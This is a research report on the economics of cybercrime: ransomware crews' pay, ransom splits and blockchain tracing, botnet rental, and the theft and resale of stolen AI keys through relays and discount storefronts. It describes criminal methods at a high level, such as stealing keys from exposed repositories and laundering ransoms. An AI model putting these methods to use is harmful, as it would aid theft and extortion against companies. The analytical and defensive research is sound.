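Researchers struggle to remove false and outdated offers from the data because they usually cannot identify the victim and check the claim. One seller advertised access to a large electronics manufacturer, then admitted two weeks later that security researchers had discovered it. Such an advertisement stays in the price statistics after the access is gone. Chainalysis found that brokers frequently buy access from each other, so the same break-in can appear in several listings. A few prolific sellers can also dominate an average. On RAMP, two users wrote 78.8% of the threads that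 Rapid7 analysed.

Private deals may be the largest gap in this evidence. Kivilevich found that new brokers first advertise widely to build a reputation, then deal privately with returning customers. Public listings therefore overrepresent newcomers and access that regular customers did not want. The average monthly number of listings fell 35% in the second quarter of 2021, which KELA attributed to brokers moving deals into private conversations. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar move during 2026.

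Darkweb IQ counted about 4,400 private offers of access in the second half of 2025, more than eight times the 530 public threads that Rapid7 found on five forums. The ratio is only approximate, because the two firms counted different things and one thread can offer access to several companies. It still suggests that most of the trade happens outside the public forums.

The forums also keep changing. Gibson (2026) reports in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* that Russian-speaking criminals have struggled to replace the relationships they had built around XSS and RAMP, two of the forums in these price series, after repeated takedowns. Future averages will have to come from a different set of forums, which makes another misleading jump quite likely. A single advertisement, such as one offering access to a hijacked AI agent for $25,000, is even weaker evidence than these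 averages, because one asking price cannot show what such access normally costs.

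## How ransomware crews and botnet operators divide the work: leaked records, infiltration and payment traces

Leaked internal records show much more of the business than forum advertisements, which show only what a broker hoped to be paid. In the records, criminals ask for their wages, haggle over ransoms and tell each other where to send the money. Since 2022, such leaks have exposed at least five extortion groups: Conti, Black Basta, LockBit, The Gentlemen and the Silent Ransom Group. Researchers have also traced ransoms through the bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger of every payment in that currency.

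### The jobs in one attack

An attack can begin with an access broker, who sells an affiliate a working login to a company's network. The affiliate explores the network, tries to gain administrator rights and copies sensitive files. The operator supplies the file-locking software, a control panel for managing victims and a website for publishing stolen data. A negotiator bargains with the victim. A money launderer then turns the cryptocurrency into cash or coins that are harder to trace.

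Negotiators use victims' stolen files to prepare. Black Basta usually opened by demanding 1% to 3% of the victim's annual revenue, according to Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025). When a Canadian real estate company with revenue of about $103 million offered $400,000, the negotiator, known as tinker, studied its stolen financial records and concluded that it could hardly pay more, but the group's leader, known as gg, wanted to push for $500,000. LockBit's affiliates also read what they had stolen, and sometimes told victims that their insurance would cover the ransom.

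One person may do several of these jobs. In May 2026, someone offered internal chats from The Gentlemen for sale for $10,000, and parts of them soon circulated on forums. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), an administrator called zeta88 built the locking software, ran the control panel, managed payouts and took part in negotiations. zeta88 also carried out attacks. Check Point collected software samples from 29 of the group's attacks, and four contained the administrator's contact ID.

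Analysts reading the same chats can disagree about who did what. Check Point thinks zeta88 and an account called hastalamuerte are very likely the same person. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) instead describes hastalamuerte as an apparent access broker who worked with the group. If Check Point is right, some of what KELA took for dealings with a broker was the administrator handing out work.

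### Staff and pay

A Ukrainian security researcher leaked more than 168,000 of Conti's chat messages in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In one message, a manager known as mango reported the group's monthly wages to its head. The main team of 52 people cost $97,447, and another 16, who took software apart to see how it worked, cost $23,347. With three smaller teams, the total was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. *Money Over Morals* notes that these 81 people were probably only one part of Conti.

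Conti's recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and described the work vaguely or falsely. Some recruits wondered why their employer had no name and paid in cryptocurrency. A count of criminal advertisements would miss all of this hiring. The hiring also supports the argument in *Entanglement* that criminals can find much of the labour they need outside the underground.

Black Basta, which former Conti members founded in 2022, was also largely an employer. In February 2025, an unknown person leaked about 200,000 of the group's messages, sent over a year from September 2023. In *Behind Black Basta*, Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025) counted 49 accounts, of which 21 were active for at least 250 days. Most messages were sent between 8:00 and 19:00 on weekdays, and traffic dropped sharply over the New Year holidays. Some members worked and slept in a shared office. One account,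 gg, sent 83,450 messages, about two in every five.

Pay in the group was very unequal. Analyst1 found that callers, who phoned victims to pressure them, earned about $5 for each call that led to a conversation, and $20 to $50 on a good day. The negotiator tinker probably received a salary plus 1% of each ransom. The senior programmer yy, who ran the group's servers, seems to have had no salary and received 10% to 15%.

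The payment amounts support these percentages. Analyst1 lists a payment of 0.18682 bitcoin to tinker and one of 1.8682 bitcoin, exactly ten times as much, to yy. They look like 1% and 10% of a single ransom of about 18.7 bitcoin. Analyst1 dates tinker's payment to December 2023 and yy's to June 2024, but the dollar values it gives imply a bitcoin price of about $43,000 for both. Another payment that it dates to the same day in June implies a price of about $70,000, so the June date for yy's payment is probably a mistake.

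Several analysts portrayed Black Basta as an efficient business, while the security firm Prodaft described a gang struggling with internal conflict, as SecurityWeek noted. The chats contain evidence for both, and a gang can keep fixed office hours and still have internal conflict.

LockBit was closer to a franchise, with a low-tier affiliate programme that anyone could apply to join for $777. In May 2025 someone hacked its control panel and published a database covering December 2024 to April 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database contained 75 user accounts, 62 of them labelled "newbie", and 2,338 bitcoin addresses for collecting the joining fee. Only 12 of those addresses had received any money. Other applicants may have paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace, but LockBit apparently still sent out far more invitations than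 it sold places.

The newest leak is from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data and threatens to publish it. Martin's *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (2026) describes thousands of messages from August 2025 to September 2026, in which members directed people in the United States they called agents. The FBI has separately warned that members of the group visit offices posing as IT staff. According to Palmer's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (2026), which calls the group Luna Moth, people skilled at deceiving victims worked on the same target as more technical attackers. The messages alone don't prove that the events they describe took place, because the archive also contains boasts, abandoned plans and violent fantasies.

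### Buying access and producing it in-house

Conti mostly produced its own access. It shared members with the group behind Trickbot, malware that had infected large numbers of computers, and Trickbot supplied the first foothold in victims' networks. Conti also tried to recruit outside suppliers, a closer arrangement than buying a login from a stranger. In late 2021 an account speaking for the group advertised on the RAMP forum for people with their own botnets, preferably ones that included many company computers in the United States.

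Black Basta's own members also carried out most of the break-ins. Analyst1 found that the group rarely shared a ransom with an outsider who had supplied the access. gg looked for new ways into companies, took part in attacks and handled negotiations, according to Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak*. Yoshikawa and colleagues think the group kept members together in an office partly to prevent leaks, but its chats leaked anyway.

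The Gentlemen used both approaches. Members broke in through poorly protected network equipment, searched infostealer logs for company logins, and bought access from brokers, including one who obtained it through RAMP. One member specialised in processing the logs, and another seems to have checked what each piece of access was worth. A group with these skills can buy cheap, unsorted passwords and do the broker's work itself.

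One victim dealing with a LockBit affiliate was confused, and said that a rival group, RansomHub, had attacked it. The affiliate explained that he had moved to LockBit and brought the victim's data with him. The affiliate therefore controlled the data, the most valuable thing in the deal, and could replace the operator.

Leaks can't show how common bought access is across all ransomware groups, but records from companies that investigate attacks give a rough idea. The security firm Mandiant traced 30% of initial infections in its 2025 data to an earlier compromise, up from 15% the year before, according to Chapman's *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*. Such cases often involve a broker who passed the access on. The figure is an imprecise measure of sales, because an intruder can hand access to a partner without selling it, and some logins that brokers sold probably appear in the statistics as stolen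 passwords. Google Cloud reports that a third of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with a confirmed or suspected software flaw, and attackers who can exploit such flaws themselves don't need a broker.

Some groups bypass brokers with a method that requires little technical skill. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) warned senior partners at law firms that several groups were calling them directly, using contact details from the firms' websites.

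### How a ransom is split

Analyst1 traced a $756,624 ransom from an attack in which an outside affiliate worked with Black Basta. gg received $151,323, or 20%, leaving $605,301 for the affiliate. Two smaller ransoms from the same affiliate's attacks were split almost the same way.

The affiliate pays for access out of its share. If access cost $1,000, the median asking price in two of the forum surveys described earlier, that was less than 0.2% of the ransom. Most attacks bring in nothing, so an affiliate may buy many logins for each victim who pays, but even 20 failures at that price would cost only $20,000. The operator pays staff out of its share. If tinker had negotiated this ransom for the usual 1% commission, he would have earned $7,566.

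When Black Basta's own members carried out an attack, the leader, gg, kept far more. After a victim paid nearly $6 million on 28 May 2024, gg passed on about $2.4 million, or 40%, for the others involved to share. The table applies the terms found in each leak to the same $756,624 ransom.

| Arrangement | Operator's share | Operator receives | Left for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti with affiliates | 5–40%, most often 20% | $151,325 at 20% | $605,299 |
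| Black Basta with an outside affiliate | 20% | $151,323 | $605,301 |
| LockBit with affiliates | 19–20% | $143,759–151,325 | $605,299–612,865 |
| The Gentlemen with affiliates | 10% | $75,662 | $680,962 |
| Black Basta with its own members | About 60% | About $454,000 | About $303,000 |

The figures for the Conti and LockBit shares come from blockchain payment records, while The Gentlemen's 10% comes from the group's advertisements and leaked internal chats. In one case in the leak, the group first demanded $250,000 and settled for $190,000, which would have given the operator $19,000. Several affiliates often work on the same attack and divide the remaining 90% among themselves.

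The Gentlemen used this generous split to recruit. Krebs on Security (2026) credits the split with attracting skilled hackers quickly and reports that the group became the second most active by number of victims. The software matters less than it once did, and operators have to compete for affiliates, who can take their skills, and sometimes their victims, to a rival.

The Gentlemen also let affiliates negotiate the ransom and collect it in their own cryptocurrency wallets, so the operator had to rely on them to hand over its 10%. Muncaster's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (2026) describes an affiliate who cheated the operator and ran a parallel leak site while extorting two dozen victims. LockBit's records suggest it was more cautious. In 16 of the 19 cases that Castaño and colleagues could trace, 19% to 20% of the ransom went to an address from LockBit's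 own database, often almost as soon as the ransom arrived. The rest was sometimes moved only days later.

Outside specialists do some of the laundering. When a Black Basta member called timber wanted 12 million rubles in cash, gg accepted 3.4 bitcoin and probably used an illegal exchange service that delivers banknotes for a percentage. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency from all kinds of crime in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Some ransomware affiliates don't use specialists, and more than a quarter of the money in the traced LockBit ransoms went straight to ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges.

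### Payments to brokers and total ransoms

Blockchain analysis can measure the trade between brokers and ransomware groups without relying on asking prices. Chainalysis traced $14 million to access brokers in 2025, about the same as in 2024 but far more than the roughly $1 million in 2020. Some of the growth since 2020 may reflect better tracing. Ransom payments in 2025 totaled about $820 million, about 58 times the payments to brokers.

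That ratio suggests that brokers, as a group, earn a small part of the money that passes through ransomware. It does not measure the return on buying access, because many ransoms come from attacks in which no broker took part, and brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who do not use ransomware. A broker who takes a share of the ransom instead of a fixed price may also be hard to recognise on the blockchain.

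*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* also reports that unusually large payments to brokers tend to precede increases in ransoms and in victims named on leak sites by about 30 days. Chainalysis tested this by comparing ransoms in the 30 days after the days in 2025 when brokers received the most money with the average for the year. Ransom payments began to rise almost immediately, and the number of American victims named rose after a lull of about ten days.

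A delay of a month is plausible. In the Gyrodata case described earlier, the DarkSide group named its victim 33 days after a broker sold the access. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it sounds. Chainalysis counted the top quarter of days, about 91, as large-payment days, so the 30-day periods must overlap heavily. An almost immediate rise in ransoms also comes too soon for most buyers to have broken in, locked the files and negotiated a payment. Affiliates may simply buy more access during busy periods, when victims of earlier attacks are also paying ransoms.

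| Year | Total ransom payments, by Chainalysis's estimates |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million (first estimate $813 million) |
| 2025 | $820 million so far |

The totals for 2021 to 2023 come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*, which summarises Chainalysis's figures. The 2025 total is likely to rise as investigators identify more payments. Chainalysis raised its first estimate for 2022 by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and its first estimate for 2024 by almost 10%. If it raises the 2025 total by the same proportion as the 2024 one, the new figure will be about $900 million, a slight increase on 2024 instead of the 8% fall it first reported.

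A rival estimate in TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* supports the same conclusion, putting ransom payments in 2025 at about $850 million, essentially unchanged from 2024. TRM also reports that ransomware groups' wallets received $1.3 billion in total, but that figure includes transfers from other groups, so treating it all as ransoms would count some of the money twice.

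Total ransom payments held steady in 2025, while the number of victims that ransomware groups claimed rose by 50%. Only about 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share on record, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

### How investigators attribute addresses

A bitcoin address has no name attached, so every figure above depends on somebody having worked out who controlled which address. Investigators start with addresses whose purpose they know. According to Chapman, Chainalysis gets these from ransom notes, posts on criminal sites and companies that help victims. Investigators also find addresses in leaked chats.

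For *Money Over Morals*, researchers searched the Conti chats for bitcoin addresses and found 666. They read the ten messages before and the ten after each address, then labelled it as a salary, a reimbursement, a ransom or something else. To check that they agreed, three of them separately labelled the same random sample of 100 messages. Their agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

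They then used these addresses to find others. When two addresses pay into the same transaction, one person or group probably controls both, because spending from an address requires its secret key. The researchers also noticed that many known Conti ransoms were immediately split into two payments by an exact percentage. They searched for other addresses that split money this way, had received almost all of it from reputable exchanges or from one large unidentified source, and had sent some of it on to an address in the leak. They found 75 likely ransom addresses, which had received $83.9 million.

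Any of these steps can go wrong. The search accepted only splits in multiples of 5%, so it would have missed the 22.5% splits that another firm, Elliptic, found in several Conti ransoms. It could also match an unrelated business that divides its income in round percentages, although the other conditions make this less likely. TRM uses the usual 80/20 split to tell affiliates from operators, but this would fail for Black Basta's in-house attacks, in which the leader kept the larger share.

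An address in a gang's chat may belong to someone outside the gang. Analyst1 warns that Black Basta's members also discussed addresses of suppliers and money exchangers. In January 2024 gg sent yy exactly one bitcoin, then worth $42,845. The chats show that yy had asked gg to launder a bitcoin and was getting it back, but on the blockchain alone the payment looks like a wage or a commission.

Tracing ransom payments into an exchange can greatly inflate estimates of a group's income. In seven LockBit cases, the ransom ended up at one of two addresses that had each received more than 200,000 bitcoin. Castaño and colleagues found that both belonged to exchanges, which pool their customers' deposits. An investigator who attributed both addresses to LockBit would credit the group with tens of billions of dollars, whereas the 19 ransom addresses in the chats had received 6.77 bitcoin, or around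 $600,000.

Tracing also misses payments, such as those in Monero, for which LockBit's affiliates sometimes offered victims a discount of about 20%. Some expenses are also easier to find than the income that paid for them. Traced payments to Conti came to $77.9 million and its traced expenses to $31.2 million, but most of a ransom usually went to an affiliate. If Conti kept 20% of the $77.9 million, it received only $15.6 million and could not have paid its staff. Either it kept more by carrying out many attacks with its own employees, or the traced ransoms are a small part of the total, and probably both. Chainalysis traced $180 million to Conti for 2021 alone, and members handled most ransoms outside the leaked chats, where they requested their wages.

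### What botnet operators rent out

Botnet operators usually keep control of their devices and rent them out in three main ways.

**Installations.** Dropper services can charge for each device that receives the customer's malware. Caballero, Grier and colleagues made the first large measurement of this trade by infiltrating four such services (*Measuring Pay-per-Install*, 2011). They wrote software that imitated the small program these services use to deliver customers' malware, then repeatedly requested deliveries from internet addresses in 15 countries. They collected more than a million files without infecting anyone. Of the 20 most widespread malware families at the time, 12 used pay-per-install services.

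Around 2010, the advertised price of a thousand installations was $100 to $180 in the countries most in demand, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. The operator can install several customers' malware on the same device and be paid each time. Because the rates are old, they are more useful for understanding how the product works than for estimating its price today.

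**Attacks for hire.** The customer chooses a website, and the service floods it with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions limit how long each attack can last. In 2016 Brian Krebs obtained the hacked customer database of a service called vDOS, which charged roughly $20 to $200 a month and had earned more than $600,000 in two years. Many of these services use rented servers instead of infected devices, so their prices don't always show what a botnet costs to rent. But according to Cloudflare's report on attacks in the third quarter of 2025, distributors were renting out portions of Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated one to four million devices, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

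**Residential proxies.** Operators also rent out the home internet connections of infected devices so that customers can disguise their traffic. Krebs reported in October 2025 that Aisuru's operators had adapted the botnet to supply proxy companies, a quieter and steadier business than attacks. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient described a related botnet, Kimwolf, with more than two million infected devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Its operators made money from all three products and offered unlimited proxy traffic for about $1,400 a month.

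Proxy services also have wholesalers and retailers. IPIDEA, a Chinese service that Google disrupted, advertised millions of home connections for rent in any week. Chainalysis reports that the same people controlled several apparently separate proxy brands, which shared cryptocurrency wallets and some of which advertised on criminal markets. A customer of one of these brands may not know whose device carries the traffic.

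### Why some access is sold and some is rented

Brokers usually sell access to a company only once, because a second intruder would interfere with the buyer's attack, and the victim closes the way in afterwards.

An infected television box is worth almost nothing to any single customer, but it can serve many. The operator has to keep control of the devices to update the malware, replace lost devices and keep rival botnets out. Customers don't care which devices they get. If ten customers each paid the top 2011 rates to install malware on the same thousand devices, the operator would receive $1,000 to $1,800, about the median asking price for access to one company.

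This comparison is consistent with the earlier predictions that criminals will rent out the use of stolen AI keys, as they do with the television boxes, and sell hijacked AI agents privately, as they do with valuable company logins. A GPU cluster fits neither pattern well, because customers can share it but the seller can't easily replace it.

The division between sale and rental is not strict. Genesis Market sold access to infected devices one at a time, but its customers mainly wanted the stolen logins. Trickbot shows why an operator might refuse to rent or sell. A botnet that spreads widely will infect some computers inside large companies. Renting out one of these with the home computers would earn cents, and selling access to it might earn $1,000, but Conti could use it to demand a ransom of several million dollars.

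## Stolen AI keys: evidence from decoy servers and incident investigations

People who study stolen AI keys mostly have to work from the victim's side, without the messages between criminals that ransomware researchers can read. They investigate a very large bill, or they leave a fake AI server online and record who attacks it. These methods show the theft in some detail, but to establish that anyone sold the stolen access, investigators also have to connect it to someone with customers. It took them about two years to do that convincingly.

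### Sysdig's early cases

When Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024, it described attacks in which thieves had stolen cloud credentials, the logins and keys to an account through which a company rents computers, storage and often AI models. The targets included models from OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert.

Researchers predicted at the time that attackers would turn the practice into a business. Morin (2026) recounts in *LLMjacking* that some attackers soon began to use reverse proxies, servers that forward requests through several stolen accounts, as a relay does. The proxies alone did not show that anyone was paying for access, because they would be just as useful to a gang sharing stolen accounts among its own members as to a seller.

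Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, from September 2024, describes a tenfold rise in requests to AI models during July and links some of the use to countries under sanctions. Attackers had also started to switch on models that the victim had never enabled. Sysdig estimated that a thief using the advanced models of the time, such as Claude 3 Opus, could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, nearly three times its earlier figure. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because investigators have since published actual charges.

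### Pillar Security's decoys

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, made the first public attempt to connect such attacks to a particular shop. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated common mistakes, such as leaving a company's self-run AI server open to the internet without a password. The decoy therefore recorded attacks on exposed servers, which are a different target from API keys.

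Over 40 days, the decoy recorded the 35,000 attack sessions mentioned earlier. (Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 a day, but these figures work out to 875.) Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three steps. Automated scanners searched the internet for exposed AI servers. Somebody then tested each server to see which models it offered and how well they answered. Finally, a storefront sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, advertising on Discord and Telegram and accepting PayPal as well as cryptocurrency.

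The evidence linking the tests of exposed servers to the storefront is fairly good. Cohen and Fogel tied an internet address that ran the tests to the storefront's own infrastructure. The storefront's administrative page also displayed the alias of the person they believe ran it. The evidence linking the storefront to the initial scanning is weaker. The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning, on average, which could mean that the storefront did its own scanning or only read other people's published results.

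Pillar did not show that anybody bought access to a server found in this way. Cohen and Fogel report no test purchase and no customer's request arriving at the decoy, so the storefront may have tested the decoy and never used it. The storefront also advertised access to dozens of commercial providers, while a server that a company runs for itself normally offers models that anyone can download. Some exposed servers forward requests to a paid provider at the owner's expense, but the storefront probably needed keys or accounts from elsewhere too.

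The 35,000 sessions also don't measure the size of the storefront's operation, because Cohen and Fogel attribute them to several attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between that campaign and the storefront.

A month later, Sysdig announced that further investigations had confirmed the early predictions of a market. Morin describes the same marketplace that Pillar found, with the same campaign name and payment methods, so the announcement endorses Pillar's findings and should not count as a second discovery.

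### From a stolen key to a relay in minutes

Stronger evidence came in August 2026 from Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's *Token Jacking* covers relays that their operators and customers commonly call transfer stations. Many of them advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers found credentials that a company had accidentally exposed and used them in a relay within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered and stopped the theft.

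Unit 42 linked web domains that hosted relay software to huge numbers of requests made at victims' expense. One internet address that it connected to an attack also hosted a public page with prices for different AI models. Unit 42 could therefore follow traffic from a victim's account to a machine that was offering AI access for sale, whereas Pillar had caught a shop testing servers for possible use.

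The speed also means that the people who stole these credentials either ran the relay themselves or had a standing arrangement with someone who did, because finding a buyer, proving that a key works and agreeing on a price would take more than a few minutes. This fits the earlier prediction that short-lived keys would go into pools and relays would sell the use of them.

Unit 42 describes several ways thieves get AI keys. They collect developers' logins with infostealers or fake login pages, then use them to create new keys and remove spending limits. They also search for keys in badly protected code repositories and file storage. Some spread malicious software packages that infect whatever a developer publishes next and copy credentials each time they spread. Unit 42 adds that access brokers readily sell developers' corporate accounts, but it gives no prices or numbers of sales.

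It also argues that relays need stolen credentials because nobody can make money by buying AI use at full price and selling it at a discount. That is true of resale, but a relay can also get cheap access from free trials or card fraud. A low price alone is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof that a relay uses stolen keys.

An investigation in Singapore found evidence of an earlier step, in which stolen logins are offered for sale. Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes an intruder who entered a logistics group's cloud account in June 2026, created access keys and started an unusually large machine. The company shut everything down within two hours of beginning its response. Blackpanda, the incident-response firm it called in, later found that someone had offered the employee's stolen login on a criminal marketplace in May.

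The order of events suggests that the intruder bought the credential, but the thief could also have used it after failing to sell it. Blackpanda names no price or buyer. It based its inference that the intruder wanted to resell AI use on what they had set up, because the machine ran for about nine hours without receiving any software. More than ten other corporate accounts had leaked in the same way.

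### Google's mixers

The fullest account of the trade is *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant investigated several thefts that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

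Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google did not disclose the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. The published figures come from large cases that Google chose to describe, so they can't be used to calculate an average. Some press reports also exaggerated how fast costs rose. TechRadar, in *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, reported costs reaching six digits "in six minutes", while Google's investigators described large spikes within hours.

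Most intruders got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. Sugue reports that in several cases, the intruder switched on the cloud provider's AI services, which the victim had never used. A company can therefore receive a very large bill for AI models it never used.

One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges and tried to create additional keys in victims' accounts. It also ran a web page that appeared to let people apply to join a group of AI users and tricked them into handing over their login sessions. People looking for shared access may therefore have had their own accounts shared. Another intruder signed victims up for pay-as-you-go use of expensive models and kept checking the charges on the billing page.

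Google distinguishes the intruders from the mixers, who run relays and storefronts. In one investigation, it saw two separate groups coordinating to break in and make money from the access. This is better evidence of specialisation than Pillar's three steps. Cohen and Fogel attribute those steps in one place to three connected actors and in another to a single operator. But Google's two groups could have divided the proceeds, as ransomware operators and affiliates do, without one selling access to the other.

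Jet Night, the mixer that Google describes in most detail, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to Tredger (2026) in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, so Jet Night was 40% to 76% cheaper. Google linked the service to more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and to nearly $1 million in charges to one organisation. Reports of Google's findings differ on who sent the requests. Duggan attributes them to Jet Night itself, and Tredger to an actor linked to the service. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, writes that an attacker sent them and that the costs reached the victim through Jet Night.

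Google believes that Jet Night depends on stolen keys to make a profit. Its $60 unlimited plan is hard to explain otherwise, because a few heavy users could each cost an honest seller thousands of dollars. However, a seller can limit those losses by slowing down heavy users or secretly giving them a cheaper model. The charges to the victim are stronger evidence, because they show that Jet Night, or somebody working with it, used access that another organisation paid for.

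Half a million requests in eight hours is about 17 a second, too many for one person to type, so they came from many customers, automated software or both. If these requests produced the whole bill, they cost almost $2 each on average. That is a lot for a short question but plausible for an AI agent that sends a long document or a lot of code with every request.

### How fast the charges build up

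The earlier illustration of a key's value assumed charges of $200 an hour for ten hours. Several published thefts were much faster.

| Theft | Charges | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's company, reported by Tom's Hardware | $82,314 | 48 hours | About $1,700 |
| An AI evaluation non-profit, reported by Duggan | About $600,000 | Three weeks | About $1,200 |
| Google's most expensive days, reported by The Hacker News | Over $100,000 | One day | Over $4,100 |

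The non-profit is evidently METR, whose loss was mentioned earlier. Its case shows that a stolen key can keep working for weeks even under heavy use. A developer, not a security company, made the first case public in a Reddit post. The developer feared that the bill would bankrupt the business, and Google's first reply suggested that the charges would stand. Neither case establishes that anyone resold the access.

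These thefts are probably unusual. People report an $82,000 bill because it is shocking, while a key that stops working after $50 of use attracts no attention. A typical stolen key could easily be worth less than the one in the illustration.

### What a bill says about criminal income

When a victim is billed $1 million, the criminals may have earned much less. At $60 a month, Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. Its actual number of subscribers is unknown, but a few assumed numbers illustrate the possible gap.

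| Subscribers | Seller's income for the month | Average use per subscriber that would cause a $1 million bill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| 16,667 | $1,000,000 | $60 |

The last row is unlikely because customers who used only $60 of inference a month at official prices would save nothing by subscribing. The discount relay that Kirk examined had nearly 900 active users. A relay of that size charging Jet Night's price would take in about $54,000 a month, or just over 5% of the victim's bill. Even that percentage overstates the seller's income relative to the bill if the bill built up in a few hours, because the subscriptions cover the whole month.

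The gap is much smaller when a relay charges for each use. At the 40% to 60% discounts on the storefront that Pillar found, customers would pay $400,000 to $600,000 for $1 million of inference. The same bill could therefore mean a few thousand dollars of income or several hundred thousand, depending on how the seller charges, or none if the thief used the models personally.

The earlier formula, which ties revenue to use, doesn't apply to unlimited plans. A mixer that sells one earns nothing extra when customers use more, but it also loses nothing as long as the victim pays. It has little reason to limit their use until heavy use starts to get keys cancelled. This may help explain why victims lose so much compared with what the storefronts charge.

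Adding up victims' bills would therefore greatly overstate what criminals earn from this trade. The total would still be a reasonable measure of the harm if victims have to pay, and Unit 42 found that they have very little chance of getting the money back.

### Who uses the stolen access

Many relay customers are developers who want cheaper AI, according to Unit 42. Okta's analysts, cited in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, concluded from e-mail addresses and connection services that many users were probably in China, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's services are unavailable. These findings cover cheap AI access in general, including relays with no stolen keys. Unit 42 also warns that rival states could use relays to train their own models cheaply, but it describes no case of this.

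Criminals also want the models for their own work. Alexander Feick, an AI specialist at the security company eSentire, says "a lot of hacker crews just want LLM tools". The company found ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini subscriptions for sale on underground markets. Some of Google's intruders used their access themselves and had no need to sell it. One ran AI agents on a victim's account and installed a backdoor that used a model to work out how to carry out its instructions, TechRadar reports.

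The clearest example of a criminal product that runs on stolen keys is an AI agent, offered on a restricted forum, that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The seller supplied the software but no model, so buyers had to add stolen keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They could also limit how much the agent spent. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this example from research by the security company Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026.

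This creates demand for the keys themselves, because the buyer of this tool, unlike a relay's customer, has to steal a key or get one from somebody else. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling keys specifically to power such scanners, whereas the earlier prediction was that most final customers would prefer a relay. Both could be right if ordinary customers use relays and a smaller group of hackers buys keys in bulk. A tool with a spending limit also suggests that some buyers want a key to last, perhaps because heavy use would alert its owner.

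How well the tool works is unclear. The seller's dashboard showed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the figure. Some findings may be minor weaknesses that nobody could use to break in.

Criminals can also get AI without stolen keys. Bitsight saw a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run without a provider checking the requests. One reseller charged $0.053 for a million units of input text to GLM, about 95% less than the official service's price of $1.12. Criminals who are satisfied with such models have less reason to pay for stolen access to commercial ones, so demand for stolen keys should depend on how much better the strongest commercial models are at the tasks criminals use them for.

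### How much of a market this is

There is good evidence of sales between strangers at the retail level, one of the four signs of a market described at the beginning. Sellers advertise on public channels, and Kirk found that many openly describe their goods as stolen session tokens. Jet Night posted outage notices on its Telegram channel, which suggests it had customers. The outages would be expected if its supply kept getting cancelled, though legitimate services have outages too.

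The evidence that thieves sell keys wholesale to mixers is weaker. Google saw groups cooperating, Unit 42 reports that brokers sell developers' accounts, and Blackpanda found one credential on a marketplace before an attack. None of this evidence shows what mixers pay for a working key or how often they buy from strangers. Mixers may well get most of their keys from a few regular partners, or steal them themselves.

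The two groups that Google observed show that roles are specialised in at least some cases. Prices are easy to compare, and Jet Night's discounts overlap with those at the storefront that Pillar found. There is very little evidence about how deals are enforced. A monthly plan limits a cheated customer's loss to $60, and a buyer who pays through PayPal can at least try to dispute the payment. These protections might be enough for cheap retail access, but a mixer that paid thousands of dollars for a batch of keys would want stronger ones.

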